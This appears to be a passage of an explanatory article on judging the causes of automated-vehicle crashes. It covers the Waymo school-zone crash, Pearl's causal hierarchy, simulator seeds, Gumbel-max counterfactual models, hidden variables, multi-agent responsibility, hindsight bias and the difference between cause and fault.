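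Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, disputes the comparison but not the arithmetic. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that the model considers only what a driver does once the child is visible. He argues that a careful driver would have expected children near a school at drop-off time and adjusted beforehand. He made a similar point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) and added that such a driver might have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video so that others could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

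If Waymo's figures are right, a car that approached at 15 mph and began to brake equally hard at the same point would have stopped before it reached the child. At that rate of braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225.

If the human driver in Waymo's model takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², hitting the child at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph means that she appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. The same driver approaching at 14 mph would have needed 8.7 metres to react and stop, and so would have narrowly avoided hitting her. Waymo's claim can therefore be correct for a driver who approaches at 17 mph but misleading as a comparison with a careful driver, who may have chosen a lower speed.

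But Koopman's argument also needs evidence of how fast careful people drive past that school, which neither the company's model nor the car's log can provide. Measurements of traffic there at drop-off time would help, although average drivers are not necessarily careful.

The official accounts differ on whether the vehicles near the child were double-parked or queuing, which affects how much caution was reasonable. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation five days after the crash, describes several double-parked vehicles and a child who ran from behind one of them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school camera, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign, with the girl getting out of the last one and crossing in front of it. The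 crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was below the limit at that spot.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question concerns the seconds before the girl appeared, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause in its preliminary account of March 2026.

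## What can no event log settle?

More evidence could narrow the dispute over the Santa Monica crash. But however much data they collect, analysts cannot settle some other questions, such as whether a different action would have prevented a particular crash in which chance also played a part.

### Two worlds with the same crash rate

Suppose a hidden fair coin determines what happens each time an agent meets another car. In world A, heads means a crash and tails means no crash, whatever the agent does. In world B, braking reverses the result.

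| Coin | World A, no braking | World A, braking | World B, no braking | World B, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Crash | Crash | Crash | No crash |
| Tails | No crash | No crash | No crash | Crash |

In both worlds, the crash rate is 50% if the agent brakes and 50% if it does not. Logging a million drives, or making the agent brake in a random half of them, would produce the same figures in both worlds.

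Now suppose the agent crashes without braking. The coin must have shown heads. In world A, braking would not have helped, while in world B it would have prevented the crash. The analyst can't tell from the logs which world this is.

Traffic can work like World B. Suppose an agent reaches a crossing after two seconds if it keeps its speed, and after three seconds if it brakes gently. A cyclist behind a hedge will cross its lane after either two or three seconds. Braking prevents a crash with the faster cyclist but causes one with the slower cyclist. If the log shows when the cyclist reached the lane, the coin is no longer hidden, and the analyst can calculate what braking would have done. The difficulty comes only from chance events that the log leaves out.

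### Observing, intervening and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version of this example, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A patient takes a drug and dies. In one model the patient would certainly have survived without the drug, and in another the patient would have died anyway. Both models predict the same results for every clinical trial of the drug.

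Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining:

| Level | Question about braking | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | How often do drives with hard braking end in a crash? | Event logs |
| Intervening | How often would drives end in a crash if the agent had to brake? | Reruns with forced braking |
| Imagining | This agent crashed without braking. Would it have crashed if it had braked? | The mechanism, including how chance enters it |

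Event logs may show more crashes after hard braking even if braking prevents crashes, because agents brake hard mostly when they are already in danger. Forcing agents to brake removes this distortion, but it still gives only a crash rate, not whether braking would have prevented a particular crash. Bareinboim and colleagues divide causal questions into three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactual) and prove that complete knowledge of one level almost never settles every question at the next. A causal model picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

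Individual questions can still have clear answers. Suppose 60 of 100 drives crash without braking and 25 crash with it. At most 25 of the 60 would have crashed either way, so braking would have prevented at least 35 of them, or 58%. The same reasoning gives a range for other crash rates:

| Crash rate without braking | Crash rate with braking | Chance that braking would have prevented a given crash |
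|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| 60% | 25% | 58 to 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 89 to 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% |

The first row is the two-worlds example, the worst case. The last row is the earlier agent that usually brakes at 2 seconds. Braking at that point always works for this agent, so an analyst can say with confidence that braking would have prevented that crash.

An analyst who assumes that braking never causes a crash can replace each range with its lowest value. This assumption, called *monotonicity*, selects world A in the two-worlds example. It is false for the cyclist behind the hedge and for any agent that another car might hit from behind.

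Reruns with new random numbers show the effect of an intervention, which is all a developer needs to decide whether the agent should brake earlier. The question of whether earlier braking would have prevented one particular crash matters more to a court or an insurer.

### Stored seeds and shifted draws

A simulator seems to avoid this problem because its randomness comes from a seed. The analyst can restore the seed, change the agent's action and rerun the scenario. Bareinboim and colleagues agree that anyone who knows the mechanisms can simulate what would have happened, and mention Newtonian physics as a possible case.

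This works only if the seed controls every chance event. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even when the seed is the same. CARLA also doesn't record how many pedestrians it placed in the scene, which can be fewer than the user requested.

Changing an action, like removing a vehicle, can change which random numbers later events receive. Suppose a program takes all its random numbers from one list, and a pedestrian steps into the road if their number is below 0.2. In the recorded drive, the pedestrian gets the fourth number, 0.9, and stays on the pavement. In the rerun, the agent brakes, and the program uses an extra number to decide how quickly the driver behind reacts. That driver gets the fourth number, so the pedestrian gets the fifth, 0.1, and steps out.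 If the agent hits the pedestrian, the analyst may conclude that braking was dangerous, although the pedestrian stepped out only because the program had used an extra number.

Programmers can prevent this by giving each road user a separate list, with one number reserved for every time step whether or not the program uses it. The pedestrian then keeps the 0.9. But the programmer still has to decide what a driver's number means once the situation has changed. Worlds A and B could both be programs that read the same stored coin flip, and no comparison with real crash rates would show which one was right. A rerun with the same seed shows what would have happened in the simulator, but applying that result to a real road assumes that chance works there as it does in the program.

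### Gumbel-max models

The same difficulty arises when a chance event has more than two outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates it with four unnamed outcomes. The table below uses the paper's probabilities for four ways another driver might react when an agent merges ahead.

| Reaction | Agent signals late (recorded) | Agent signals early |
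|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 25% | 0% |
| Keep speed | 25% | 25% |
| Brake | 30% | 25% |
| Change lanes | 20% | 50% |

In the recorded drive, the driver kept their speed. The log cannot settle what they would have done if the agent had signalled early. A program might divide the range from 0 to 1 among the four reactions according to their probabilities, in the order of the table, and draw a random number to pick one. The recorded reaction shows that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With an early signal, any number in that range selects "brake". If the programmer had listed "change lanes" before "brake", the same number would select "change lanes". Both programs give every reaction the right probability, but they predict different reactions for this driver.

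Oberst and Sontag consider the switch to braking unreasonable, because the early signal made braking less likely and left "keep speed" as likely as before. To rule out such switches, they propose *counterfactual stability*, which allows an outcome to change from i to j only if the probability of j rose by a larger factor than that of i. Here the outcome can change only to "change lanes", whose probability rose by a factor of 2.5.

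Their *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this rule. It gives each outcome j the score

log p_j + g_j, with g_j = −log(−log u_j),

where p_j is the outcome's probability and u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome with the highest score happens. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the analyst samples values of g that fit the recorded outcome, keeps them fixed and changes the probabilities. In the merging example, the driver would have kept their speed with a probability of 77% and changed lanes with a probability of 23%.

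In the two-worlds example, the model's answer always matches world A. Braking leaves the probability of a crash at 50%, so counterfactual stability doesn't allow the outcome to change. This answer comes from the assumption of counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag acknowledge no data could test.

In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom and Maddison (2021) propose choosing a model by a measurable criterion, such as how little its estimates vary, instead of defaulting to Gumbel-max. This makes the estimates steadier but not necessarily correct. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that other models also satisfy counterfactual stability, but defends Gumbel-max as the only natural choice for language models if one accepts the Thurstone decision process, a classic theory of how choices arise. An analyst would need a separate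 reason to believe that this theory fits drivers.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found a case where Gumbel-max oddly raises an outcome's probability from 60% to 65%, even though that outcome had been possible in the recorded step and had not happened. They add a rule against this and calculate the range of answers across all causal models that fit the known probabilities. In their example, the range is 0 to 100% without any assumptions, and assuming both the new rule and counterfactual stability narrows it to exactly 60%.

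An analyst can report such a range along with the assumptions behind it. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) has two terms that suit cases where nobody knows how the environment responded. An action "certainly causes" a result if it is a cause under every response the environment could have made, and "possibly causes" it if it is a cause under at least one.

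### Hidden variables

Suppose an agent drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 metres away on an icy road, and the log doesn't record the road's grip. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 25 metres. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it would take 100 metres. An analyst whose model is based mostly on data from dry roads will wrongly conclude that braking would have prevented the crash.

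Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this kind of error with simulated sepsis patients. They removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records of 1,000 patients and trained a treatment policy on the rest. In 10% of the cases, the model predicted that a patient who died would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of them, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. When the researchers tried the policy on new simulated patients, it did worse than the treatment in the records.

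They recommend using such results to choose cases for experts to check against other records. For a crash, these could include video, weather reports and data on the car's actual braking. A reviewer who saw ice in the video would immediately reject the claim about braking.

Analysts can sometimes estimate an average effect even when a variable that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome wasn't recorded. Foster and colleagues use an *instrumental variable*, which influences the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and has no link to the hidden variable. Suppose developers want to know how speed affects crashes, and unrecorded traffic density affects both. They can use target speed as the instrument by choosing it at random for each drive. If raising the target by 1 m/s raises the actual speed by 0.5 m/s and adds two crashes per 100 drives, then each extra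 1 m/s of actual speed adds four crashes per 100 drives (2 ÷ 0.5). This calculation assumes that effects are proportional, and the result is an average across drives, so it can't show whether speed caused a particular crash.

### Crashes built from many small actions

Suppose an agent is about to pass a parked car with 60 centimetres to spare. It makes ten decisions a second, and for four seconds each one moves it 2 centimetres closer. After 40 decisions it has drifted 80 centimetres and scrapes the car. Undoing any one decision would still leave a drift of 78 centimetres, so no single decision made the difference. Undoing 11 would have prevented the scrape, but there are more than two billion ways to choose 11 decisions out of 40.

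In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) look for the smallest number of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result. Their program works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state and number of changes still allowed, it calculates the best average return the agent could get even under the least favourable probabilities that fit the data and assumptions. It then picks the smallest number of changes that reaches the required return.

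The number of actions that would have had to change depends on what outcome counts as good enough. In one small grid world, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most paths but never got it to its goal, while changing two would have got it there on more than 60% of paths. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes, so an analyst relying on it might think a crash had a simpler cause than it did. The tests covered grid worlds, simulated sepsis and an aircraft task, but not driving. The method also needs a finite list of states, so an analyst studying driving crashes would have to divide positions and speeds into coarse steps.

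For the scraped car, the number 11 is informative, but the choice of decisions is arbitrary. It makes more sense to treat the four-second drift as one action and check whether the agent drifts towards parked cars in other drives. Analysts then have to decide where one action ends and the next begins, and the count will depend on where they draw those boundaries.

### Crashes between learning agents

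Suppose an agent cuts in front of another car at 1 second and causes a crash. If it had waited, its policy would have made it cut in at 2 seconds and crash anyway. Preventing the crash requires two changes, so the agent's degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's scale is 1/2. A less reckless agent that also cut in at 1 second, but would have stayed in its lane if it had waited, gets a higher score of 1 for an identical crash.

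Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this problem with an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would have done so later if the first chance had passed. They count an action as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed scenario. Under this rule, the later poisoning becomes a background condition and no longer lowers the assassin's score, and both drivers in the example get a score of 1.

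In experiments with a card game, the largest total change that such corrections made to the players' responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. The definition of responsibility therefore matters a great deal, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

The calculation also requires full knowledge of the causal model and the chance events. Simulator developers may have much of this knowledge, but on public roads the other car's policy may belong to a competitor. In self-play, dividing responsibility between two cars has little practical use, since the developer has only one policy to correct.

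Asking how an action had its effect can be more useful. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined a simulated case in which a clinician followed an AI system's advice and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice at one step would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect came from the later decisions the clinician and the AI would have made, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. After a motorway crash, the same method could separate the direct effect of braking from the effect of other drivers' reactions to it. But the method needs a further assumption about how chance works, because without it different causal models would give different percentages.

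### Reviewers who know the ending

People tend to find an event more predictable once they know it happened, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Anyone who reviews a crash log knows how the drive ended. The earlier agent that usually brakes at 2 seconds still avoids a crash in 91% of drives if it does not brake at 1 second. But a reviewer who sees only a drive that ended in a crash may call that decision reckless, without considering the many drives in which it did no harm.

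Knowing the outcome can also lead reviewers to excuse an agent, because a crash may look inevitable in retrospect. Gigaflow's developers knew that all 202 events they reviewed were collisions when they judged which ones their agent had caused.

Reviewers could instead watch recordings that stop at the decision in question, with crashes and safe drives in random order, then rate the danger and say what the agent should do next. If they rate the crash recordings no more dangerous than the others, the warning signs were probably not visible at that point. Reviewers who learn that half the recordings end in a crash will start to expect one, so comparing ratings between crash and safe recordings is safer than relying on the absolute ratings.

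The same test would help with the Santa Monica crash. Critics who say a careful driver would have slowed down know that a child was about to appear. People who had not heard of the crash could watch the video until just before she became visible and choose a suitable speed. Their answers would be better evidence of what a careful driver would do, though a video may not show everything a driver would notice.

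### From cause to fault

The positions and speeds in an event log don't determine who is at fault in a crash. When two cars approach a junction at right angles and collide because neither brakes, both failures to brake are causes, since either driver could have prevented the crash by braking. If one car faces a stop sign, its driver is at fault, but moving the sign to face the other car would shift the fault to the other driver without changing any position or speed in the log.

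Judging fault requires a norm as well as a log. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) gives the example of a driver who falls unconscious and causes an accident but is not responsible for it. A log of speeds and steering might look the same for a driver who was reading a text message and so was responsible.

People easily confuse causing harm with breaking a rule. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments in which a gardener ignores instructions and uses a fertiliser that kills some plants. Asked about the fertiliser's effect, participants mostly blamed the gardener. They did so less often if the gardener had picked the wrong fertiliser by accident, although the plants died in the same way. A reviewer who has to name the cause of a crash may likewise name whoever broke a rule. Asking separately what would have prevented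 the crash and who broke which rule makes this confusion less likely.

Someone also has to choose the norm for judging the car's behaviour. Kacianka and colleagues point out that in the Uber crash in Tempe, the car might be accountable to a regulator, the company or the safety driver, and each could apply a different standard. A regulator may care most about road safety, and a company about avoiding a public relations disaster.

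Benchmarks publish their at-fault rules before testing, which lets others check each verdict. The verdict still depends on the values in the rules, such as the braking rate in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Measurements can show how hard a car can brake, but regulators or courts have to decide how much of that braking a driver may rely on.
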